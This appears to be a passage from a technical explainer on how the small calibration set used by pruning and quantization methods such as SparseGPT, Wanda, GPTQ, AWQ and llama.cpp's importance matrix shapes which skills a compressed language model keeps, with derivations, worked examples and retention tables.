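# What language models lose when a small calibration set guides pruning and quantization

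## Pruning, quantization and the calibration set

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned during training and then fixed. Llama-3.1-8B, a model Meta released in July 2024 that compression researchers often use as a test case, has about 8 billion of them. At 16 bits per weight they fill 14.96 GiB (a GiB is 2^30 bytes), according to the documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Many laptops and consumer graphics cards cannot hold that much. Compression shrinks a trained model so that it fits on cheaper hardware or runs faster. The two most common methods are pruning, which deletes weights, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits.

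The weights are arranged in layers, each of which feeds the next. The basic step inside a layer is a multiplication, which Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, write as y = Wx + b, where x is the list of numbers coming into the layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and y is the output. Simple nonlinear functions follow these multiplications, because without them a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step. Compression researchers call the numbers that flow through the layers activations. The weights are the same whatever the model reads, but a line of Python and a Swahili proverb produce different activations. The choice of text used to guide compression can therefore affect the result.

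### Pruning

Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning removes. Unstructured pruning can set weights in any position to zero. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) introduced an unstructured pruning method that removed 50 to 60% of the weights of OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-weight model, with little loss on the paper's tests.

This freedom helps accuracy but suits hardware badly. A zero in an ordinary file takes as much room as any other number, so a half-pruned Llama-3.1-8B still fills 14.96 GiB unless the file stores only the surviving weights and their positions. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* that a standard sparse format needs 16 bits or more to record the column of each surviving weight. With 16-bit weights, these positions use at least as much space as 50% sparsity frees. A map with one bit per weight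 takes less space, but graphics processors still gain little speed from zeros in irregular places.

Mishra and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed the 2:4 pattern, in which every group of four consecutive weights contains at least two zeros. Each of the two remaining weights takes 16 bits, plus 2 bits for its position, so a group takes 36 bits instead of 64, or 44% less. NVIDIA's Ampere chips can multiply matrices with this pattern up to twice as fast as dense ones. The 4:8 pattern, which requires four zeros in every eight weights, is looser because all four zeros can be adjacent.

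At the same sparsity, a model tends to lose more under a stricter pattern. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the pruning method Wanda and tested it with all three patterns on LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model. The intact model averaged 59.99% on seven tests. With half the weights removed, the average fell to 54.21% for unstructured pruning, 52.76% for 4:8 and 48.53% for 2:4.

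Structured pruning removes whole parts of the network, such as channels or entire layers. llama.cpp has an option that drops any layers the user lists. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of about 218 million weights each, so removing one saves about 0.4 GiB at 16 bits, without a special format or chip. However, structured pruning greatly reduces accuracy. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on an overall score where 100 means no loss. At 50% sparsity, the structured method LLM-Pruner scored 68.6, while Wanda, an unstructured method, scored 86.8.

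Mixture-of-experts models have layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Pruning can also delete the experts that seem least useful. Llama-3.1-8B has no experts, so it cannot be pruned this way.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp does this. In its simpler formats, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale, s, for each block. It then replaces each weight w with q, the whole number nearest to w/s. In the simplest 4-bit format, q ranges from −8 to 7. When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.047 is stored as 2 and used as 0.04.

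Eight bits allow 256 different values, four bits 16, three bits 8 and two bits only 4. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values. The variance of the rounding error is about the square of that gap divided by 12, so it grows about fourfold with each bit removed. Smaller blocks reduce the error because an unusually large weight stretches the scale for fewer other weights, but every extra scale takes storage, so llama.cpp's 8-bit format uses 8.5 bits per weight.

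| Llama-3.1-8B stored as | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, uncompressed | 16.0 | 14.96 | none |
| 16-bit with 2:4 pruning | 9.0 | 8.4 | 44% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 | 7.95 | 47% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_S) | 4.7 | 4.36 | 71% |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 3.6 | 3.41 | 77% |
| 2-bit (IQ2_XXS) | 2.4 | 2.23 | 85% |

The sizes of the uncompressed and quantized models come from llama.cpp's documentation. The 2:4 row applies the 36-bit figure from Mishra and colleagues to every weight. This slightly overstates the savings from pruning, since in practice the first and last layers are usually left unpruned. Even so, deleting half the weights in this pattern saves less memory than rounding all of them to 8 bits.

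Some methods round the activations as well as the weights. This requires knowing how large the activations get, which depends on the model's input.

### Methods with and without calibration text

A data-free method uses only the model's weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, and plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest available value. Both work when compression is mild. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed completely beyond 30%.

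Calibrated methods also run a small sample of text through the model and record the activations. SparseGPT and Wanda do this for pruning, and the widely used GPTQ and AWQ do it for quantization. Their formulas differ, but all four use the sample to estimate which weights, or channels of weights, matter most to a layer's output. Calibration is optional in llama.cpp, though its documentation "highly" recommends supplying an importance matrix, a file of statistics that a companion tool gathers from sample text.

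Another approach is to train the model to tolerate compression. In quantization-aware training, the network learns while its weights are being rounded, so it can adapt to the error. Mishra and colleagues apply the same idea in their 2:4 recipe. They train a model, prune it, then repeat the whole training run with the pruned weights held at zero. They found that with this much retraining, magnitude was a good enough criterion for choosing which weights to remove.

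Few people can afford to train a large language model twice. Yang and colleagues say this cost is why post-training methods, which compress a finished model with little or no further training, are more popular. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantized a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on a single graphics processor. In methods like this, a very small calibration set partly replaces retraining.

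### The calibration set

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) defines calibration data as a small set of unlabeled examples used to generate layer activations. The examples carry no correct answers, so the uncompressed model's own behaviour is the standard. The usual set has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens.

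Calibration sets stayed this small because larger ones seemed to add little. Williams and Aletras cite earlier findings that SparseGPT stops improving beyond 128 examples and that Wanda needs as few as eight. Those findings mostly concern general text prediction, so they don't show whether eight or 128 web pages are enough for tasks such as mathematics.

The most common source of calibration text is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a filtered collection of English web pages. Others are WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a large and mostly English mixture of web pages, books, papers and code that the research group EleutherAI assembled for training models. AWQ uses a sample from the Pile.

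C4 owes much of its popularity as a calibration set to its early use in GPTQ. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random segments of C4 because it was generic text. This kept data from the test tasks out of calibration, so they could call their results "zero-shot". Frantar and Alistarh used the same approach for SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues used SparseGPT's calibration data for Wanda so that any difference in the results would come from the method. These decisions were sensible and helped make comparisons between methods fair, but none involved checking whether calibrating on C4 preserves everything a model can do.

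C4 lasted as the default partly because researchers generally believed that the choice of calibration data hardly mattered. Williams and Aletras trace this belief through the papers that introduced the main methods, and their own experiments gave reason to doubt it. C4 has nevertheless remained the default. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), for example, uses it as the general-purpose baseline, on the grounds that it resembles pretraining data and covers many topics.

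Calibration sets vary in practice. NVIDIA's model card for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, an 8-bit model, lists CNN and Daily Mail news articles as the calibration set. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes calibration sets of 524,288 tokens, twice the usual number, made up of coding or mathematics problems and the models' own correct solutions. These solutions include long chains of reasoning, so the coding set for Qwen3-30B-A3B holds only 48 examples.

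### How researchers score a compressed model

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the usual test text is WikiText.

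Perplexity is good for detecting a broken model. OPT-175B has a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, Frantar and colleagues measured 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with plain rounding. At 3 bits, GPTQ gave 8.68, while plain rounding gave about 7,300, so the model no longer worked. Plain rounding does not always fail this badly at 3 bits. The perplexity of Kurt's smallest 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 7.32 to only 8.96. That version was made with llama.cpp, which gives each small group of weights its own scale, whereas the rounding that Frantar and colleagues tested used one scale for a whole row. The two models also differ.

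Perplexity on WikiText is a limited test of calibrated methods because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary English prose, which is what most calibration sets contain. When the calibration set comes from WikiText, the method tunes the model to the same kind of text it will be scored on.

The other usual score is average accuracy on a group of short tests, such as HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, BoolQ and ARC. Most of these tests are multiple-choice questions about everyday situations or simple science. Williams and Aletras collected all ten zero-shot tasks used in the papers on four leading methods and noted that they mainly test commonsense reasoning. He, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* that most research on calibration data measures only perplexity and performance on commonsense questions.

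Raw scores are hard to compare across compressed models because the original models had different scores to begin with. Retention adjusts for this by dividing the compressed model's score by the original model's score on the same test. Neural Magic's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024), an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, averages 65.90 on a standard group of tests, against 66.47 for the original, so its retention is 99.1%. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calculates retention for each test and then averages it within each skill, because a single overall average can hide a large loss in one skill.

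On multiple-choice tests, retention can overstate how much ability a model has kept, because guessing earns points. After magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity, OPT-175B's score on PIQA fell from 81.07% to 54.73%. That is 68% retention, but PIQA offers two answers per question, so random guessing would score about 50%. On LAMBADA, where the model must produce the missing last word of a passage, the same pruned model scored 0.02%.

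A good average score can also hide a loss that calibration text didn't cause. Kurt's 3-bit model retained 94% of its average score across five tests. It retained 99% of its score on HellaSwag but only 88% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Kurt's basic command for making these models includes no importance matrix, so the rounding itself must have caused the drop.

In other cases, the calibration text is clearly responsible. Williams and Aletras pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT ten times, changing only the random calibration sample from C4. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. Experiments that hold the model, method and strength of compression fixed are the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the calibration set. But they can still understate that effect, because if every sample is English web text, any loss that such text fails to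 prevent will look like an unavoidable result of compression. Which losses do perplexity and average accuracy miss, and which of those come from the calibration text?

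## How calibration text decides which weights are kept

Calibration text affects a compressed model only through the activations it produces, which each method reduces to sums and averages. SparseGPT and Wanda use these numbers to select which weights to delete. GPTQ uses them to adjust weights as it rounds, and AWQ uses them to set how finely to round each channel. The same unsuitable text can therefore damage a model differently depending on the method.

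### The layer-wise objective

Searching for the best compressed version of a whole model at once is far too large a calculation, so most post-training methods treat each layer as a separate problem. They record the inputs that reach a layer while the model reads the calibration set. Then they look for compressed weights that turn those inputs into nearly the same outputs as before. If X holds the recorded inputs, with one column per token, and Ŵ is the compressed version of the weight table W, the aim is to minimise

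‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the old and new outputs. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, describe this as by far the most popular objective for quantizing weights with calibration data.

Each row of W produces one output, and the total error is the sum of the errors of the rows, so a method can consider one row at a time. Call the row w and the change that compression makes to it δ. The row's error is then

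δᵀXXᵀδ = ½ δᵀHδ, where H = 2XXᵀ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Its entry for inputs i and j is twice the sum, over all calibration tokens, of input i times input j. The diagonal entries measure each input's total strength, and the off-diagonal entries show which inputs were active together.

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy note that the calibration set affects the error only through these second-order statistics. If a legal contract and a cake recipe gave the same H, they would lead to the same compressed layer. H is a sum that weights all tokens equally, so an input that is active on few tokens contributes little unless its values on those tokens are very large.

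### The cost of removing a weight

Deleting weight j forces δⱼ = −wⱼ, but the other weights in the row can move to make up for the loss. The best adjustment is the δ that minimises ½ δᵀHδ under this constraint. At the minimum, Hδ must be zero in every position except j, which makes δ a multiple of column j of H⁻¹, the inverse of H. The constraint then fixes the multiple:

δ = −(wⱼ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) × (column j of H⁻¹).

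Putting this δ back into the error gives the removal cost:

wⱼ² / (2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ).

The factor 1/(2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) is the sum of squares of the part of input j that no linear combination of the other inputs can reproduce. So even a large weight can be removed with little added error if its input was weak or rare in the calibration text, or if other inputs carried the same signal.

Both formulas come from Optimal Brain Surgeon, an early-1990s pruning framework that used them to approximate how a deletion changes a whole network's loss. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) applied them to single layers, where they are exact because the error is quadratic and starts at zero. Its algorithm deletes one weight at a time and updates the remaining weights after each deletion. It prunes ResNet50, an image network with about 25 million weights, in a little over an hour. Llama-3.1-8B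 has about 320 times as many weights, and the running time grows faster than the number of weights.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT makes the same calculation affordable by giving up some of the possible corrections. At the start, all rows of a layer share one H, because H depends only on the inputs. Once different rows have lost different weights, an exact method needs a separate inverse for each row. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by going through the columns of W from left to right and letting each correction change only the columns still to come. All rows can then use the same sequence of inverses. For each layer, the steps are:

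1. Compute H from the calibration inputs, add 1% of the average diagonal value to every diagonal entry, and invert the result. The addition, called damping, keeps the inverse stable. It also treats every input as slightly active, even one that stayed at zero throughout the text.
2. Take the next 128 columns, calculate the removal cost of every weight in them, and mark the cheapest ones. At 50% sparsity, this means half the block.
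3. Go through those columns one by one. Set the marked weights to zero and apply the correction to later weights in the same row.
4. Move to the next 128 columns. Their weights have already changed, so their costs take the earlier deletions into account.

The width of the block affects how much the calibration text influences which weights are kept. All the weights in one column multiply the same input, so they all have the same [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ. If SparseGPT chose within one column at a time, it would delete the smallest weights in each column, and the text would affect only the corrections. In a wider block, SparseGPT compares weights on different inputs, so the text also influences which ones it keeps. Frantar and Alistarh found that single columns and nearly full-width blocks both gave significantly worse results than blocks of moderate width.

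Restricting the corrections increases layer error fairly little. In the first half of OPT-2.7B, a smaller version of OPT-175B, layer errors averaged about 20% higher than with an exact correction for the same deletions.

### Wanda

Wanda drops the corrections altogether. If a method deletes weight j and leaves the rest of the row alone, the error is wⱼ² times the sum of squares of input j. The square root of that is Wanda's importance score:

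|wⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖,

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of its summed squares over all calibration tokens. Sun and colleagues show that the score also follows from SparseGPT's removal cost, by leaving out the damping and ignoring every entry of H off the diagonal. Wanda needs no matrix inverse, and its scores can be 300 times faster to compute.

Wanda ranks each weight only against others in the same row and removes the same share from every row. At 50% sparsity, every output therefore loses half its weights, whereas SparseGPT can remove more from one row than from another. Sun and colleagues found that ranking by row consistently beat ranking across the whole layer in language models, even for plain magnitude pruning. They did not see this pattern in image classifiers.

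The main reason to include activations in a pruning score is that some inputs are much larger than others. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a small set of channels carries values about 100 times the usual size, and the model's predictions depend on them. Magnitude pruning deletes small weights on these channels, while Wanda tends to keep them because it multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input.

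The norm also depends on how often an input is active. An input that has size a on a share p of N tokens, and is zero on the rest, has norm a√(pN). If an input is active on one token in 1,000, its weight must be about 32 times as large as the weight on an always-active input of the same size to get the same score.

Wanda prunes each layer before measuring the inputs to the next, and SparseGPT also works through the layers in order. Removing weights from an early layer can therefore change the activations that later pruning choices depend on.

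### A two-weight example

Suppose an output is the sum of two weighted inputs. The first input is always 1 and has a weight of 0.5. The second is 1 on a share p of the tokens and 0 on the rest, and has a weight of 2.0. The output is 0.5 on most tokens and 2.5 on the tokens where the second input is 1. Pruning to 50% sparsity removes one of the two weights.

With N calibration tokens, Wanda scores the weight of 0.5 at 0.5√N and the weight of 2 at 2√(pN). At p = 0.001, the second score is about 0.063√N, so Wanda removes the larger weight. The output on the rare tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the output on the other tokens doesn't change. The two scores are equal when 2√p = 0.5, or p = 1/16. Above that share, Wanda removes the weight of 0.5 instead.

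For SparseGPT, XXᵀ has the entries N, pN, pN and pN. Leaving out damping, the removal costs per token are

- 0.25(1 − p) for the weight of 0.5
- 4p(1 − p) for the weight of 2.0.

These are also equal at p = 1/16. With only two weights, the full removal error always ranks them as Wanda does, because the off-diagonal entries reduce both errors by the same proportion. With three or more, the rankings can differ. The actual algorithm corrects only later columns, which moves the threshold slightly, to 1/17 if the constant input comes first and about 1/15 if it comes second.

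SparseGPT's correction does little for the rare tokens. When SparseGPT removes the 2.0 weight, the formula for δ changes the remaining weight from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2p, the average of the original output over all tokens. At p = 0.001, this is 0.502, so the output is off by 0.002 on common tokens and by 1.998 on rare ones. The correction is small because one large enough to help the rare tokens would add error on the other 99.9%.

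When the second input is active on a tenth of the tokens, SparseGPT instead removes the 0.5 weight and raises the 2.0 weight to 2.5, which gives exactly the right output wherever the second input is active.

| Output on | Original | Wanda, p = 0.001 | SparseGPT, p = 0.001 | Wanda, p = 0.1 | SparseGPT, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens without the second input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0 | 0 |
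| tokens with the second input | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The SparseGPT columns assume that the surviving weight comes later in the row, where the correction can reach it.

Some loss is unavoidable here, because the sparsity requires deleting one of two useful weights. The calibration text determines which tokens are affected. If the second input were active on every token of Swahili text and on no English text, more than 8 of the usual 128 sequences would have to be Swahili for its weight to be kept. Real rows have thousands of weights, and their inputs are rarely so clear-cut, but the same arithmetic applies.

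The example also helps explain why pruning results can look stable in tests that only draw new calibration samples from the same source. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-2.7B five times with different random samples of C4 and got an average WikiText perplexity of 13.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.075. A new sample of English web pages changes p very little for most inputs, but replacing the web pages with code or another language can change it by a factor of hundreds.

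Instead of counting every token equally, a method can use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the model's predictions. For a layer y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to y. Fisher information averages products of these gradients, so it contains the same products of inputs as H, but each token's contribution also depends on g. If g were equally large for every token, each row's Fisher information would be proportional to H. In practice, tokens whose predictions depend heavily on an output count for more in the row that produces that output. In *GuidedQuant*, Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025) identify two dominant approaches to post-training quantization, one based on layer-wise output error and the other on diagonal Fisher information, which ignores interactions between weights. *IMPACT*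 combines activation statistics with gradients for low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight table with the product of smaller ones. Gradients can give a rare token more influence, but they cannot give any to a token that never appears in the calibration set.

### GPTQ

Rounding is like deletion, except that the weight moves to a nearby value q instead of to zero. Replacing wⱼ with wⱼ − q in the formula for δ gives the best correction for the rounding error. GPTQ makes this correction after each rounding. It doesn't need to rank weights by how much error they would add, because it rounds all of them.

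An earlier algorithm from *Optimal Brain Compression* chose which weight to round next based on how much error the rounding would add. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding in any fixed order worked almost as well in large layers. GPTQ therefore rounds one column at a time across all rows, then adjusts the columns not yet rounded. SparseGPT later adopted the same scheme. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy note that GPTQ is equivalent to Babai's algorithm, a classical way of finding a nearby point on a grid.

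In the two-weight example, suppose the available values are multiples of 0.3. Plain rounding turns 0.5 into 0.6 and 2.0 into 2.1, so the output on the rare tokens is 2.7 instead of 2.5. GPTQ also rounds 0.5 to 0.6, which is 0.1 too high. The first input is always active when the second one is, so GPTQ compensates by lowering the second weight by 0.1 to 1.9, which rounds to 1.8. The output on the rare tokens is then 2.4, so the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

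This correction depends on the two inputs being active together in the calibration text. If they never were, the off-diagonal entry of H would be zero and 2.0 would round to 2.1 as before. When the compressed model processes text where only the second input is active, GPTQ's weight gives 1.8 instead of the original 2.0. This error of 0.2 is larger than the 0.1 from plain rounding because GPTQ has fitted the weight to a pattern in the calibration set that other text may not share.

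The same corrections can move a weight further than rounding alone would. Plain rounding to multiples of 0.3 never moves a weight by more than 0.15, unless the weight lies outside the available range. GPTQ moved the second weight by 0.2, and in a real layer each weight receives corrections from all the columns before it.

### AWQ

*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) began with an experiment on which channels matter most. Rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its WikiText perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced perplexity to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37, and keeping a random 1% gave 24.23.

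Storing a few channels at higher precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies their weights by a factor s before rounding and divides their inputs by s when the model runs. Without rounding, the two changes would cancel out. With rounding, dividing the input also divides the effect of the rounding error by s. In the earlier example from llama.cpp, a weight of 0.047 on a grid with steps of 0.02 was rounded to 0.04. With s = 2, the weight becomes 0.094, which is rounded to 0.10 and acts as a weight of 0.05. This reduces the error from 0.007 to 0.003.

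This works as long as the scaled weight doesn't become the largest in its group, because the largest weight sets the group's step size. Scaling the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B by 2 lowered perplexity to 11.92. Scaling them by 4 gave 12.36, because the step size grew in about a fifth of cases, which increased the rounding error of other weights.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each channel's factor to

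s = (average size of the channel's activations)^α

and uses the same α for all the channels in a layer. It tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the calibration inputs. At α = 0 there is no scaling at all. AWQ also clips the largest weights where this reduces the error.

Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ depends little on the calibration set because it measures only average activation sizes. The text matters slightly more than that suggests, since AWQ also uses the calibration inputs to search for α. But AWQ still estimates far less than GPTQ does. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, AWQ needs 4,096 averages and one exponent, whereas GPTQ's H has about 8.4 million distinct entries. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, AWQ did better with 16 calibration sequences than GPTQ did with 192.

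Lin and colleagues also calibrated the model on either PubMed medical abstracts or Enron emails, then tested it on both. Compared with calibrating on the same source as the test, calibrating on the other source raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.33 on the abstracts and 4.89 on the emails, and AWQ's by 0.60 and 0.50. The test covers only one model and two English sources, but the result is consistent with the difference between the algorithms.

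A likely reason for AWQ's stability is that the largest channels are large on almost any text. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) examined two weight tables in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B after running AWQ with calibration sets in different languages. The same channels dominated each time, and only the sizes of their peaks changed.

### The importance matrix in llama.cpp

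In llama.cpp, the person compressing a model supplies the text for the importance matrix. The documentation gives WikiText's training set as an example, but the program accepts any text file.

The importance matrix is much smaller than H because it holds only one number per input. For each weight table, llama.cpp's *imatrix.cpp* squares every input, adds up the squares over all tokens, and counts the tokens. Wanda uses the square root of the same sum as its norm. Users can merge importance matrices from several texts by adding these sums, which gives longer texts more influence.

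The program uses these numbers when it rounds, so in effect an error on a strong input counts for more than the same error on a weak one. It therefore chooses a scale for each block that better fits the weights on strong inputs. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* gives the rule for a similar feature in tools built around vLLM, a program for serving models. That feature multiplies each weight's rounding error by the mean square of the weight's input, adds up the results, and picks the range of values with the smallest total.

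This simple statistic can work well on ordinary English. For Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM lists a WikiText perplexity of 6.24 for the uncompressed model. At 4 bits, perplexity is 6.96 with plain rounding, 6.92 with GPTQ, 6.89 with AWQ, 6.85 with importance-weighted ranges, and 6.83 with weighted ranges and GPTQ combined. The methods also mix in llama.cpp, and the documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, suggests either AWQ scales or an importance matrix to users who find the quantization errors too large.

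Some gaps in the calibration data are easy to overlook. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins, but llama.cpp recognises them in calibration text only if the user turns on an option. A default run can therefore miss the activations that the chat format normally produces. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts may also receive no tokens from the calibration text. llama.cpp counts tokens separately for each expert and can warn about any that received none.

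### What the text can change

The methods differ both in what they measure and in what they do with the measurements.

| Method | What it takes from the text | Text chooses which weights to delete | Text alters the surviving weights | Text sets scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | all of H | yes | yes | no |
| Wanda | diagonal of H | yes | no | no |
| GPTQ | all of H | no, it keeps every weight | yes | no |
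| AWQ | average input sizes and output error | no, it keeps every weight | only through scaling and clipping | yes |
| llama.cpp importance matrix | diagonal of H | no, it keeps every weight | only through scaling | yes |

Calibration text can do only limited harm when it just sets scales. Poorly chosen text makes the rounding coarser for some channels, but most weights still end up close to their original values. GPTQ can move them further. Deleting weights is the most drastic change, since it removed 2.0 of the 2.5 on the rare tokens in the example.

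Calibration text should therefore matter most for SparseGPT, which uses it to delete some weights and alter the rest. Xu and colleagues found larger differences between calibration sources with SparseGPT than with Wanda. The text should matter least for AWQ and llama.cpp at 4 bits or more. At 2 bits, one of the few available values is often zero, so the choice of scale can determine whether a small weight is rounded to zero.

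## Calibration source and the skills a pruned model keeps

If calibration text determines which weights are kept, pruning a model with web pages should preserve different skills than pruning it with mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 sources of text. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to unstructured sparsities from 30% to 60%, and repeated the 60% tests on Llama-3.1-70B. Every calibration set was the usual size, so differences in size could not affect the comparison. They did not retrain the pruned models, and averaged their results over eight random seeds.

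Five of the sources are general text: C4, Wikipedia, WikiText-2, scientific papers and DCLM, a filtered web collection. Three contain instructions or short stories, three contain commonsense questions, and two contain programming tasks. The two mathematics sources are GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MetaMath, which derives from GSM8K's training questions.

Xu and colleagues measured four skills. They tested general ability with LAMBADA and TriviaQA, and commonsense with PIQA and ARC-Easy. For coding, the model had to write short Python programs for problems from HumanEval and MBPP, and for mathematics it had to solve problems from GSM8K and the harder Minerva set. The total is the average retention across the four skills. When a test collection was also a calibration source, they calibrated only on its training questions.

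### Trading one skill for another

At 60% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B kept these percentages of its original scores:

| Method | Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Coding | Mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| SparseGPT | Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| SparseGPT | GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
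| Wanda | C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Wanda | Wikipedia | 38.8 | 80.1 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 34.9 |
| Wanda | GSM8K | 34.5 | 78.5 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 34.9 |
| Wanda | MetaMath | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 | 34.9 |
| Magnitude | none | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

When SparseGPT prunes the model using C4 as calibration data, the model keeps 60.7% of its general ability but can hardly write a working program. With MetaMath, it keeps 52.2% of its mathematical ability but only 46.2% of its general ability. MetaMath has the best total of the 15 sources, though that ranking depends on weighting the four skills equally. C4 would be a better choice for a model meant to answer trivia questions.

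Pruning with SparseGPT calibrated on C4 removed 99.6% of the model's coding ability. At the same sparsity, the model kept 59.8% when SparseGPT was calibrated on a mixed set weighted towards code. The choice of text therefore accounts for at least 59 of the 99.6 points lost with C4. The other 40 are an upper limit on SparseGPT's unavoidable loss at this sparsity, since a better calibration set might recover some of them.

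Calibrating on GSM8K text might preserve only the ability to answer GSM8K questions, so Xu and colleagues ran a second group of tests that shared nothing with the calibration sources. GSM8K text still kept 84.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical ability, compared with 55.2% for C4, but only 7.0% of its coding ability. On two other question-answering tests, C4 lost its advantage in general ability, keeping 44.2% compared with 52.6% for MetaMath, although it stayed ahead on Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that C4 harms coding is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects general ability.

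### Two ways an average hides the damage

An average can leave out the damaged skill and make the choice of calibration text look unimportant. Xu and colleagues compared four calibration sets, including C4, MetaMath and an even mixture of texts, and found that average accuracy on the commonsense benchmarks PIQA and ARC-Easy differed by only 2.85 points. Coding retention across the same sets ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%.

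Adding the missing tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because gains and losses can cancel out. Under Wanda, the four single sources in the table have totals between 34.01% and 34.93%. Replacing C4 with GSM8K lowers general ability by 7.2 points and commonsense by 2.1, but raises coding by 7.1 and mathematics by 5.7. A user would quickly notice the difference between these two models, but the total, which averages the four skills, rises by only 0.9 points.

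### Lighter pruning

At 60% sparsity almost any method does serious damage, and many people would prune less. With Wanda and C4, Llama-3.1-8B kept the following percentages:

| Sparsity | General | Commonsense | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2 | 98.9 | 101.2 | 103.7 |
| 30% | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| 40% | 91.1 | 96.5 | 77.7 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 77.4 | 91.7 | 43.4 | 32.3 |
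| 60% | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| 50%, 4:8 pattern | 58.0 | 85.3 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 39.8 | 78.7 | 3.3 | 13.4 |

Removing a fifth of the weights causes no measurable loss. As more are removed, performance on mathematics and coding falls well before performance on commonsense does. The 2:4 pattern does about as much damage at 50% sparsity as unstructured pruning does at 60%.

These runs all used C4, so they can't separate the effect of the calibration text from the effect of pruning. Xu and colleagues also compared seven sources at 40% sparsity. With SparseGPT, calibrating on GSM8K retained 87% of mathematics ability, while the other six sources retained between 66% and 69%. Calibrating on MBPP's training problems retained 91% of coding ability, compared with between 72% and 77% for the other six. Compared with C4, the matching text avoided about 60% of the loss in mathematics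 and 70% of the loss in coding, though some of that benefit may come from the shared format of the calibration and test questions. MBPP also reduced general ability to 77%, while every other source kept at least 87%.

### Why SparseGPT reacts more strongly than Wanda

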